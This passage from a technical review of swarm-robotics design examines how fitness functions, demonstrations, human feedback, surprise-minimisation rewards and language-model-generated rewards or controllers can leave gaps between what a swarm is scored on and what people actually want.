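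It isn't clear why these networks kept working after the transfer when the e-puck networks did not. The currents were twice as strong as in the simulation, and motors sometimes stopped without warning. But the boats were in open water and there was a strong reason for them to stay apart, so their behaviour rarely depended on how boats push against one another. The standard was also lower, because Duarte and colleagues ran only a few trials of each controller and did not compare the boats with a random or hand-written behaviour. Such a comparison can change the conclusion. In the swimmer-rescue trials with eight boats, the simple hand-written rule did better than the evolved behaviour.

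Duarte and colleagues wanted the swarm to carry out a complete mission, mapping the water temperature over an area. They report that a fitness function for such a goal became hard to write. So they planned the mission by hand as a sequence of stages that reused the four evolved behaviours: travel to the area, disperse, monitor, gather and travel home. Each stage lasted for a set time.

### Faults and changed surroundings

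Designers can also test the same robots under different conditions. During one monitoring run, Duarte and colleagues took four of the eight boats out of the water after five minutes and put two others in after ten. Coverage fell and rose roughly in line with the number of boats. No evolutionary trial had fewer than five boats, so the controller had not been selected for a swarm of four.

Bossens and Tarapore included such changes in evolution and then tested the robots with faults that evolution had not included. Their QED method varies six features of the simulation, including robot speed, arena size and sensor range. Each feature has four possible values, giving 4,096 combinations, and the method keeps the best controller it finds for each combination. In the test, they randomly gave each of ten simulated robots one of seven faults or none. The faults included a wheel at half speed, front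 sensors stuck at zero and wrong readings of the neighbours' positions.

Faults typically reduced the performance of the best controller for normal conditions by 23 to 25%, both for QED and for three comparison methods that sorted controllers by behaviour instead of environment. Switching to the stored controller that worked best with the faults cut the loss to between 8 and 12%, and QED had the smallest loss. Flocking still lost 60 to 80% after the switch, because all ten robots shared one controller and could not each compensate for a different fault.

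Variety also lowered performance in dispersion under normal conditions, where QED reached 81 to 87% of the best known performance, while the other methods reached 93 to 100%.

The recovery figures also leave out the time needed to find the right replacement. Trying every controller in a full QED collection ten times, for 400 seconds each, would take a physical swarm about 190 days. Bossens and Tarapore suggest a search method that needs far fewer trials, but they did not test it on a swarm.

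Simulators can also stand in for physical robots in this kind of test. Researchers at IRIDIA have designed controllers in one simulation model and tested them in a second, which they call pseudo-reality. This can show with little effort that a controller depends on details of the first model, but it can miss mistakes that both models share.

### The same formula on a real robot

None of these changes corrects a bad fitness function. In the 2021 experiments, the computer applied the same five formulas to real positions from the camera instead of simulated ones. If a formula gives equal scores to two swarms that people would judge differently, it does so on the robots too. The pairs of swarms below are invented.

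| Mission | Score | Two swarms with equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering on one of two patches | Robots on the patch that holds the majority, added up over time | Ten robots stay there throughout, or all 20 stay for the second half only |
| Homing | Robots on the patch after 120 seconds | All arrive after 30 seconds and stay, or all arrive in the last second |
| Foraging | Round trips between food and nest | All 20 robots make one trip, or four make five each while 16 sit against a wall |
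| Shelter | Robots in the shelter, added up over time | Ten robots stay inside, or 20 take turns |
| Gate | Correct crossings minus wrong ones | 20 correct and none wrong, or 30 correct and ten wrong |

These differences are harmless for some purposes, but ten robots driving against the flow would matter a great deal if the gate represented a one-way fire exit. Robot tests scored with this formula would not reveal the problem, however many were run.

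The formula for the dispersion boats had a similar loophole. Duarte and colleagues wanted the boats to spread out without losing contact with the rest of the swarm, but the formula included only each boat's distance to its nearest neighbour. Four pairs, with 20 metres between partners and 100 metres between pairs, would get a perfect distance score even though the pairs were out of radio contact with one another. The field test used the same distance, so it would have shown zero error. The researchers also plotted the boats' paths, which would clearly show a split into pairs.

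Tests on physical robots can also keep regularities that were present in the simulated trials. In the 2021 foraging mission, a lamp stood behind the nest in both the simulated and the physical arena, so a controller could score well in both by driving towards the light to return to the nest. This was legitimate, because the designers meant the lamp to help, but the result would not predict how the robots forage without a lamp. Testing that would require moving the lamp or switching it off.

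### Checks that use something other than the score

Researchers can often add a second outcome measure without running more experiments. IRIDIA's camera recorded every robot's position throughout each run, so researchers could use the recordings to measure arrival times and to count wrong-way crossings and robots that never moved. The second measure is most convincing if the designers choose it before they see the results and never use it to select controllers.

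The temperature mission had a measure of this kind, the estimated error of the map. By the end of the monitoring stage, it was below 0.14 degrees almost everywhere and below 0.24 in the corners, though no network had been evolved to reduce it. However, the estimate came from the same statistical method that filled in temperatures between the boats' readings, so it largely reflects how well the readings were spread over the area. Duarte and colleagues do not report checking the map against separate thermometers.

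Watching the robots can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. Hasselmann and colleagues mapped how long the robots spent in each place, which made the clusters along the walls easy to see. A low score alone would have indicated a problem without identifying it.

A controller that people can read also helps. Jones (2020), in *Onboard Evolution of Human-Understandable Behaviour Trees for Robot Swarms*, evolved behaviour trees, which arrange simple conditions and actions in a branching diagram. Evolved trees tend to be large, so Jones wrote software that simplifies them automatically. Jones could then explain how some of the controllers worked and even improve them, which is much harder when a controller consists of a few hundred network weights.

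Disabling a sensor tests whether a controller relies on it. If evolved search drones cover 76% of a building, and still cover 75% when none of them can sense the others, they are probably searching independently, even if they look coordinated. The networks that learned to alternate between eating and refusing would have failed a similar test, because blocking their view of the food would hardly have changed their choices.

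The faults in the QED study came close to this. In video of robots patrolling the arena's border, some swarms with faulty front sensors recovered by switching to a controller that drove backwards and used the rear sensors. But each swarm had a mixture of faults, and Bossens and Tarapore found no direct relation between the type of fault and the loss of performance. A test of what a controller depends on should disable one kind of sensor at a time, in every robot.

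The results of disabling a sensor also depend on how it is disabled. Fixing its reading at zero may produce a combination of inputs that did not occur during evolution, and the robots may then fail because of the unusual input, even if they normally make little use of that sensor. Replacing its readings with ones recorded in a different trial avoids much of this problem, because the values stay realistic even though they no longer match the robot's surroundings.

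Disabling a sensor also shows only what one controller uses. If van Diggelen and colleagues' light-seeking swarms did badly without their neighbour sensors, it would show that those robots relied on one another. Robots evolved without such sensors might still find the light another way.

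## Experiments with alternatives to a single hand-written fitness function

Robot tests cannot add a condition that the fitness function lacks, so researchers have looked for alternatives to a single formula. Some evolve many behaviours and let an operator choose. Others infer the formula from examples, ask people which behaviours look alike, reward something unrelated to the task, or have a language model turn a sentence into code. Somebody still has to convey what the swarm is for, but in a different form and at a different time, so different mistakes are possible.

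### A map of behaviours

Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms*, evolved controllers for simulated drones that had to watch an area, maintain a radio network and locate a radio transmitter, all at once. These jobs conflict, because surveillance requires drones to keep moving, while the network works best when they hover at a fixed distance from one another. To avoid deciding beforehand how much each job should count, the researchers evolved a repertoire, a collection of controllers with different trade-offs.

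Each drone reacts to eight things: its six nearest neighbours, the least visited square next to it, and the average estimate of where the transmitter is. Its controller has 29 numbers that affect how strongly each of these attracts or repels the drone, and at what distance. Three measures, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, describe what the swarm does:

- exploration, the median number of visits per cell
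- network coverage, the area within radio range of the largest connected group of drones
- localisation, the variance of the swarm's estimates of the transmitter's position, where a low value is better

The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, uses these measures as coordinates on a map. Engebraaten and colleagues divided exploration into 10 intervals, network coverage into 100 and localisation into 10, which makes 10,000 bins. A run then goes as follows:

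1. The computer draws 200 random controllers, simulates a swarm with each, and places each controller in the bin that matches its three measurements.
2. It picks controllers at random from the map, copies them and changes one number in each copy.
3. It simulates the copies and finds their bins.
4. A copy that lands in an empty bin stays there. If the bin already holds a controller, the fitter of the two stays.
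5. The computer repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has tested 40,000 controllers.

The fitness in step 4 has nothing to do with the three jobs. It is

f = 1 / (‖k‖ + ‖t‖)

where k and t list the strengths of the attractions and repulsions, and ‖k‖ and ‖t‖ are the lengths of these lists as vectors. Weak forces give a high f, which the researchers wanted because gentle movement saves battery power. A swarm that explores badly therefore keeps its place on the map unless a gentler one lands in the same bin.

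Eight runs filled an average of 2,031 bins, up from 608 in an earlier version with only the first two jobs. Engebraaten and colleagues take the increase as a sign that adding a job does not shrink the set of workable behaviours. But the earlier map had only 1,000 bins, so the share filled fell from 61% to 20%. Some of the empty bins are probably impossible to fill, since drones that explore as widely as possible can't also stay within radio range of one another.

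Noise can put a controller in the wrong bin of the map, because the same controller's measurements vary from one trial to the next. MAP-Elites does not retest controllers after adding them, so a controller that lands in a hard-to-reach bin through a lucky trial may stay there for the rest of the run. To see how often this happened, the researchers evolved maps with different numbers of trials per controller, then retested every entry 100 times and moved it to the bin that matched its average measurements.

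| Trials per controller during evolution | Bins filled at the end of the run | Bins filled after retesting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 700 |
| 5 | 1,957 | 724 |
| 10 | 1,841 | 743 |

Most of the apparent variety in the first map came from luck, as controllers that looked different in one trial behaved much the same on average. Ten times as much simulation during evolution yielded only 6% more bins after retesting, so evolving with single trials and retesting the whole map before anybody uses it may save computation. Retesting 2,937 entries 20 times each takes about 59,000 simulations, while running five trials instead of one throughout evolution takes 160,000 extra. However, the number of filled bins does not measure how useful the behaviours are.

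The operator chooses among the controllers after evolution has finished. Thousands of them fit into a megabyte of memory, and a drone can switch between them in flight because none relies on remembered information. Engebraaten and colleagues suggest that a rescue swarm could search first, then switch to filming the person and relaying messages once it has found somebody. They demonstrated the switching with 16 controllers they had picked from the map themselves.

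An operator can choose between swarms only by the differences that the map records. Two swarms that visit the cells equally often can share a bin even if one reaches them much sooner, and only the gentler one is kept. The measures can also fail in the same ways as a fitness function. In earlier experiments, the researchers used the average number of visits instead of the median, and the evolved drones flew back and forth between two cells. A swarm can also score well on the localisation measure when its estimates agree closely on the wrong place. The transmitter's position is known in simulation, so the distance between estimate and transmitter would have been a more direct measure.

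### Objectives inferred from examples

A fire officer who can't write a formula may still be able to show what the result should look like. Earlier methods for teaching swarms by example required robots that could already perform the behaviour. *Show me what you want* (Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues, 2023) introduced Demo-Cho, a method that needs only pictures of where the robots should end up. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which takes examples of good behaviour and infers a score that would explain them.

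Demo-Cho first turns an arrangement of robots into a list of numbers. For every patch of black or white floor, it converts each robot's distance x from the patch into

10^(−2x/d)

where d is the diameter of the arena. The value is 1 at the patch, 0.1 half an arena away and 0.01 on the far side. It does the same with each robot's distance from its nearest neighbour, then sorts the values, because it doesn't matter which robot stands where. Twenty robots and one black patch give a list of 40 numbers.

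The objective is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the method has to learn the weights. It starts with a random controller and looks for weights that separate the demonstrated arrangements from the one this controller produces. Chocolate, IRIDIA's method for building controllers from ready-made modules, then designs a new controller that scores well with those weights. The method adds the new controller's final arrangement to those that the weights must separate from the demonstrations, and repeats the cycle. If the robots end up too far from the black patch, for instance, the next set of weights will reward being closer to it.

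Gharbi and colleagues drew five final arrangements for each of four missions with 20 e-pucks: homing, gathering on a black patch, entering a shelter, and covering an arena with forbidden areas. They compared Demo-Cho with Chocolate and EvoStick, which were both given the original fitness formulas. All three performed about equally well in simulation and worse on the robots. The only clear difference on the robots was in gathering, where Demo-Cho and Chocolate beat EvoStick. Demo-Cho used 50 rounds of 10,000 simulations, while the other two used 10,000 simulations each.

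Five drawings therefore replaced the formula with no visible loss in performance, although the learned weights for the forbidden areas are odd. The robots were supposed to spread out and keep off three black circles, but on average the learned objective rewarded them for being near the circles, and most of all the robot closest to each one. Under the distance formula, a robot standing on a circle would get the highest possible value for that term. Closeness was probably rewarded because some robots in a well-spread swarm are close to each circle, which helped to tell the demonstrations from poor attempts.

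Gharbi and colleagues watched the robots and found their behaviour sensible, and the scores were satisfactory apart from two outliers. But the original formula doesn't strictly test whether robots keep off the circles, because it only ignores robots that stand on them. If three of the 20 robots stood there, the swarm would lose only a little coverage. Counting the robots on black floor would be a better check. The same weights could also do badly in another arena. If all three circles lay in one corner, the weights would draw robots into that corner.

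A final arrangement also doesn't show whether the robots collided on the way or how early in the run they arrived. In two of the missions, the original formula counted robots over the whole run, and Demo-Cho still did no worse than the others, probably because robots that gather quickly are also more likely to have gathered by the end. A search is harder to demonstrate this way because, if a building contains no victims, the robots can end in the same places whether they searched it thoroughly or not at all.

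Gharbi and colleagues point out that the old formulas can be used to judge the new method only on missions that already have one. They suggest that two experts could each write a formula for the same mission, one for design and the other for testing. This would make the comparison fairer to methods that learn from demonstrations. It would also help with ordinary fitness functions, since two people are less likely to leave out the same condition.

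In 2026, Kraus and Kuckling used demonstrations from people and from already trained controllers that showed whole behaviours rather than final positions. In their method, one network learns to tell demonstrated behaviour from imitations, while the robots' controller learns to produce imitations that are harder to tell apart from the demonstrations. Such demonstrations can include timing, but somebody has to be able to steer a swarm well enough to provide them.

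### People deciding which behaviours are alike

Novelty search depends on a well-chosen behaviour measure, as the charging-station runs showed. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, Mattson and Brown (2023) tried to learn the measure from human judgement instead.

The swarm consists of 24 very simple simulated robots. In the basic version, each robot has one forward-facing sensor that detects whether another robot is in view. Its controller is just four numbers, two wheel speeds for when it detects a robot and two for when it doesn't. The computer runs the swarm for 1,200 time steps and draws the robots' paths over the last 160 as a small grey picture. A neural network turns the picture into five numbers, which serve as the measure of the swarm's behaviour.

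The network learns from triples of pictures: an anchor a, a picture p that should count as similar to it, and a picture n that should not. For each triple the training tries to reduce

max(distance(a, p) − distance(a, n) + m, 0)

where m is a safety margin. If m is 1, the similar picture is 2 units away and the dissimilar one 2.5, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the dissimilar picture is at least one unit farther away than the similar one.

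The computer first makes the triples without human help, rotating and cropping a picture to get a similar one. Then a person sorts some of the pictures into classes, such as milling or wall-following, and can open a new class for anything unfamiliar. Sorting gives far more information than asking the person about triples one at a time. Sixty pictures in six equal classes yield 60 × 9 × 50 = 27,000 triples.

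Mattson and Brown tested the measures on 200 behaviours that a person had labelled. The table shows how often the measures placed two behaviours of the same class closer together than two of different classes.

| Behaviour measure | Robots with one sensor | Robots with two sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 69.1% | 61.4% |
| Five hand-written quantities, such as average speed | 84.7% | 67.5% |
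| Network trained without human labels | 86.5% | 72.1% |
| Network with human labels and a filter for dull controllers | 88.1% | 74.3% |

Surprisingly, the human labels added at most about two percentage points of this, and some of that may be due to the filter, which discards controllers whose robots hardly move or ignore one another.

Novelty search with the learned measure found an average of 6.1 distinct behaviours for robots with two sensors, compared with 5.1 when it used the hand-written quantities. One behaviour it found, in which a ring of robots circles around another ring, was new for such simple robots. But it missed a rare behaviour in which the robots follow a dented loop, which the search with hand-written quantities occasionally found.

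The result is a catalogue of swarm behaviours, each of which becomes a task only when somebody sees a use for it. Wall-following, for example, might suit robots that inspect the edge of a building. The pictures people judge leave out the first 1,040 time steps, so two swarms that end up circling in the same way look alike even if one crossed the whole arena first.

### Rewards with no task in them

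Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, went further and rewarded robots for predicting their own sensor readings. Every robot has two neural networks, and all robots carry the same pair. One network chooses the next movement. The other predicts what each sensor will read in the next time step. The fitness is

F = average over all time steps, robots and sensors of (1 − |prediction − reading|)

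The sensors read 0 for an empty grid cell and 1 for an occupied one, so a swarm that predicts every reading correctly scores 1. The movement network gets no direct reward, but it does well if it produces surroundings that the prediction network can predict.

This favours orderly, static patterns. Robots standing nose to tail in a line, for example, block one another's way, so their sensor readings stop changing. In the main experiment, 100 simulated robots moved on a square grid whose opposite edges were joined, and each could sense 14 nearby cells. On small, crowded grids the robots mostly formed clusters. On larger grids they formed pairs and lines or kept apart.

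The typical best fitness ranged from 0.71 on a 15 by 15 grid to 0.93 on a 29 by 29 grid, but much of the higher score comes from empty space. If robots are scattered at random, a network that always predicts "empty" is right about 88% of the time on the larger grid and 56% on the smaller one. Evolution therefore improved on this trivial prediction by about 5 percentage points on the larger grid and 15 on the smaller one.

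Kaiser and Hamann fixed some of the predictions in advance to get a particular pattern. For lines, they set the predictions for the four cells directly ahead of and behind the robot to "occupied" and let the other ten evolve. In a third version, they also set those ten to "empty". Each percentage comes from 50 runs.

| Grid | Lines with no predictions fixed | Lines with four fixed | Lines with all fixed |
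|---|---|---|---|
| 15 by 15 | 20% | 36% | 100% |
| 20 by 20 | 25% | 90% | 100% |

When all 14 predictions are fixed, the prediction network has nothing left to predict, so the researchers removed it. The score is then the share of sensor readings that match a template written by a person. Kaiser and Hamann describe this as a special way of defining a task-specific fitness function. One advantage over most swarm scores is that robots can calculate their own part of it from their own sensors. *Self-Organized Construction by Minimal Surprise* (2024) used the same approach for robots that push blocks together. Fixing predictions worked better there than placing a few blocks as a starting point.

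A template works for a line because a line looks much the same from every position in it, but a template for a search is much harder to write. With no fixed predictions, robots would score well by avoiding victims, since meeting one is a surprise. If a designer fixed the prediction to "victim nearby", the whole swarm could get the maximum score by gathering round the first person it found.

The patterns also depend on the simulated sensors, even when the formula stays the same. On the 20 by 20 grid, half of the 20 runs with perfect sensors produced pairs or lines. When 15% of the readings were wrong, all 20 runs produced randomly scattered robots, because a single false reading can break up a line but hardly affects a scattered swarm.

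Environment-driven evolution does not use even a general-purpose score. *Evolution of a Functionally Diverse Swarm via a Novel Decentralised Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2018) describes the basic version, mEDEA. Each robot runs one genome for a set period and broadcasts it to robots within range. At the end of the period, it randomly picks one of the genomes it has received, mutates it and starts again. A robot that has received none becomes inactive.

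Genomes still compete, because those that reach more robots leave more copies. If eight robots receive a genome and each chooses one of the four genomes it holds, that genome will have two copies on average in the next period. A genome that reaches only two such robots will average half a copy. This favours robots that meet many others and keep running. If the task is to search the far corners of a building, a robot that searches well may spend its time alone and leave no copies of its genome.

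Designers can introduce a task by changing the environment so that only robots doing the task survive, or by adding a score. *An Investigation of Environmental Influence on the Benefits of Adaptation Mechanisms* (2018) combines the two. Robots lose energy by moving and communicating and gain it by driving over tokens. Each robot compares its energy balance with its neighbours', and genomes from robots with a better balance are more likely to reproduce. The designer then specifies the task through the position and value of the tokens. If a token keeps reappearing beside a victim, robots can gain energy by returning to it instead of searching for other victims, just as they can raise a count of detections by detecting the same victim repeatedly.

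### Scores written by language models

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that people should describe what they want from a group of robots and let a language model translate the description into reward code. It claims that the sentence "The robots should work together efficiently without collisions" expresses more than any single number could.

When a language model writes reward code from a sentence, the code still has to produce a number. Writing it requires choosing whether "efficiently" refers to time, energy or distance, and how many seconds of delay are worth one avoided collision. Designers used to make these choices when they chose terms and weights. A model may make them well, and it can draw on broad knowledge of what people usually want, but a user who never reads the code won't know which choices were made.

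*LAMARL* (2025) tested such a system on a task in which robots fill a given shape. A language model wrote the reward function and a starting policy, and reinforcement learning trained the robots from there. The researchers chose their own measures of success, which were how much of the shape the robots covered and how evenly they spread out. The robots did about as well as ones using an established hand-designed method and did not collide. This is a fair test of the described task, but it was easy to set up because coverage and evenness capture nearly everything people mean by filling a shape.

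A model can also be the fitness function. One such model, CLIP, rates how well a picture matches a piece of text. *CLIPSwarm* (2024) used it to arrange drones into formations for prompts such as "Leaf", and *Participatory Evolution of Artificial Life Systems via Semantic Feedback* (2025) used it to score simulated swarms during evolution. This suits a drone show, where the task is to look right. But a swarm evolved to match "search and rescue" would be selected for producing pictures that look like a rescue, whether or not it searched every room.

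### Controllers written by language models

Other systems write the controller directly, without using a score. Jandeleit (2025), in *Training LLMs to translate Mission Descriptions in Natural Language into Controller*, trained a language model on mission descriptions paired with behaviour trees. The trees came from AutoMoDe-Maple, which designs them to maximise a fitness function. Users of the new system don't have to supply a formula, but the model learned from controllers that scored well on somebody's formula, so a condition missing from that formula could also be missing from the controllers the model writes. Jandeleit reports that beating the best existing methods remained a challenge.

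*GenSwarm* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test with many different tasks. Their system extracts a list of constraints from the user's instruction, plans a set of functions, writes and reviews the code, and runs it in a simulator. A second model watches video of the simulation and suggests corrections. The researchers ran ten tasks 100 times each with o1-mini, a language model from 2024, and 81% of the trials succeeded.

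"Succeeded" means that the robots passed numerical tests that the researchers wrote. Ji and colleagues print these tests next to the instructions, so readers can compare the two. The last column describes invented swarms that would pass the tests without following the instruction.

| Task | Instruction | Test | A swarm that passes anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Gather as quickly as possible without colliding | Every robot has another within 1 metre | Pairs scattered all over the arena |
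| Encircling | Spread evenly round the prey at a distance of 1 metre | Distances from the prey are off by less than 10 centimetres on average | All the robots on one side of the prey |
| Flocking | Move together, at least 0.5 metres apart | Positions close together and paths similar | A tight cluster that stands still |
| Pursuing | Follow the lead robot as a connected group | The robots' average position is within 1 metre of the leader, and every robot has another within 1 metre | Two groups far away on opposite sides of the leader |
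| Coverage | One robot at the centre of each equal section | A rectangle drawn round the robots fills over 80% of the area, and nearest-neighbour distances are similar | Evenly spaced robots along one diagonal |

By its printed definition, the coverage test can also reject a swarm that follows the instruction exactly, though the code may have calculated coverage differently. Nine robots at the centres of a three-by-three grid of sections span only two thirds of the arena in each direction, so the rectangle around them fills 44% of the area. A square grid laid out this way would need at least 100 robots to pass.

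These tests would make poor fitness functions. They matter less here because Ji and colleagues kept them out of the design process. Nothing in that process favoured scattered pairs or a diagonal line, so a bad swarm could pass only by accident. Although 81% of trials passed the tests, the share that did what the user asked could be higher or lower.

The video check comes closer to comparing behaviour with the description, but it made little difference. In a second experiment, which used six of the tasks and GPT-4o, 74% of trials succeeded with the video check and 71% without it. With 600 trials in each condition, chance could easily produce a gap this large. Newer models may be better at both writing the code and judging the video.

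The instructions also contain a good deal of the solution. The encircling instruction specifies the radius and that each robot gets its own angle, and the coverage instruction includes a way to divide up the arena. This is a priori knowledge in Nelson's sense, written in English rather than a formula. The system had more trouble when the instructions were vaguer.

In *CommandSwarm* (2026), a language model turns a spoken or written command into a behaviour tree, and ordinary software then rejects any tree that is malformed or contains an action not on an approved list. This check can keep robots from doing something forbidden, but it can't show whether a tree made entirely of approved actions will search the building.

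*Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison. Its system lets people steer a group of robots with hand gestures, after describing in words what each gesture should do. A central computer coordinates the robots, so they are not a self-organised swarm, but the same test would work for one. The researchers built 15 behaviours by hand from descriptions, had three language models write the same behaviours, and compared where the robots were supposed to go. The two versions matched closely enough in 91.4% of 270 trials. For new shapes described in medium or little detail, they matched in 69%. Some of those mismatches may be reasonable readings of a vague request.

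Nazzari and colleagues compare two formations by listing the distances between all pairs of robots in each, sorting both lists and adding up the differences between them. Rotating a formation doesn't change these distances. So if a user asks for a square to be squeezed vertically and the code squeezes it horizontally, the two formations count as identical, although only one of them may fit through a narrow gap.

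The operator noticed a related mistake during one of the demonstrations. The operator had asked for two new gestures, one to deform the formation vertically and one horizontally, but both did the same thing. The operator pointed this out in ordinary language, and the model corrected a single line of code. The exchange took 25 seconds.
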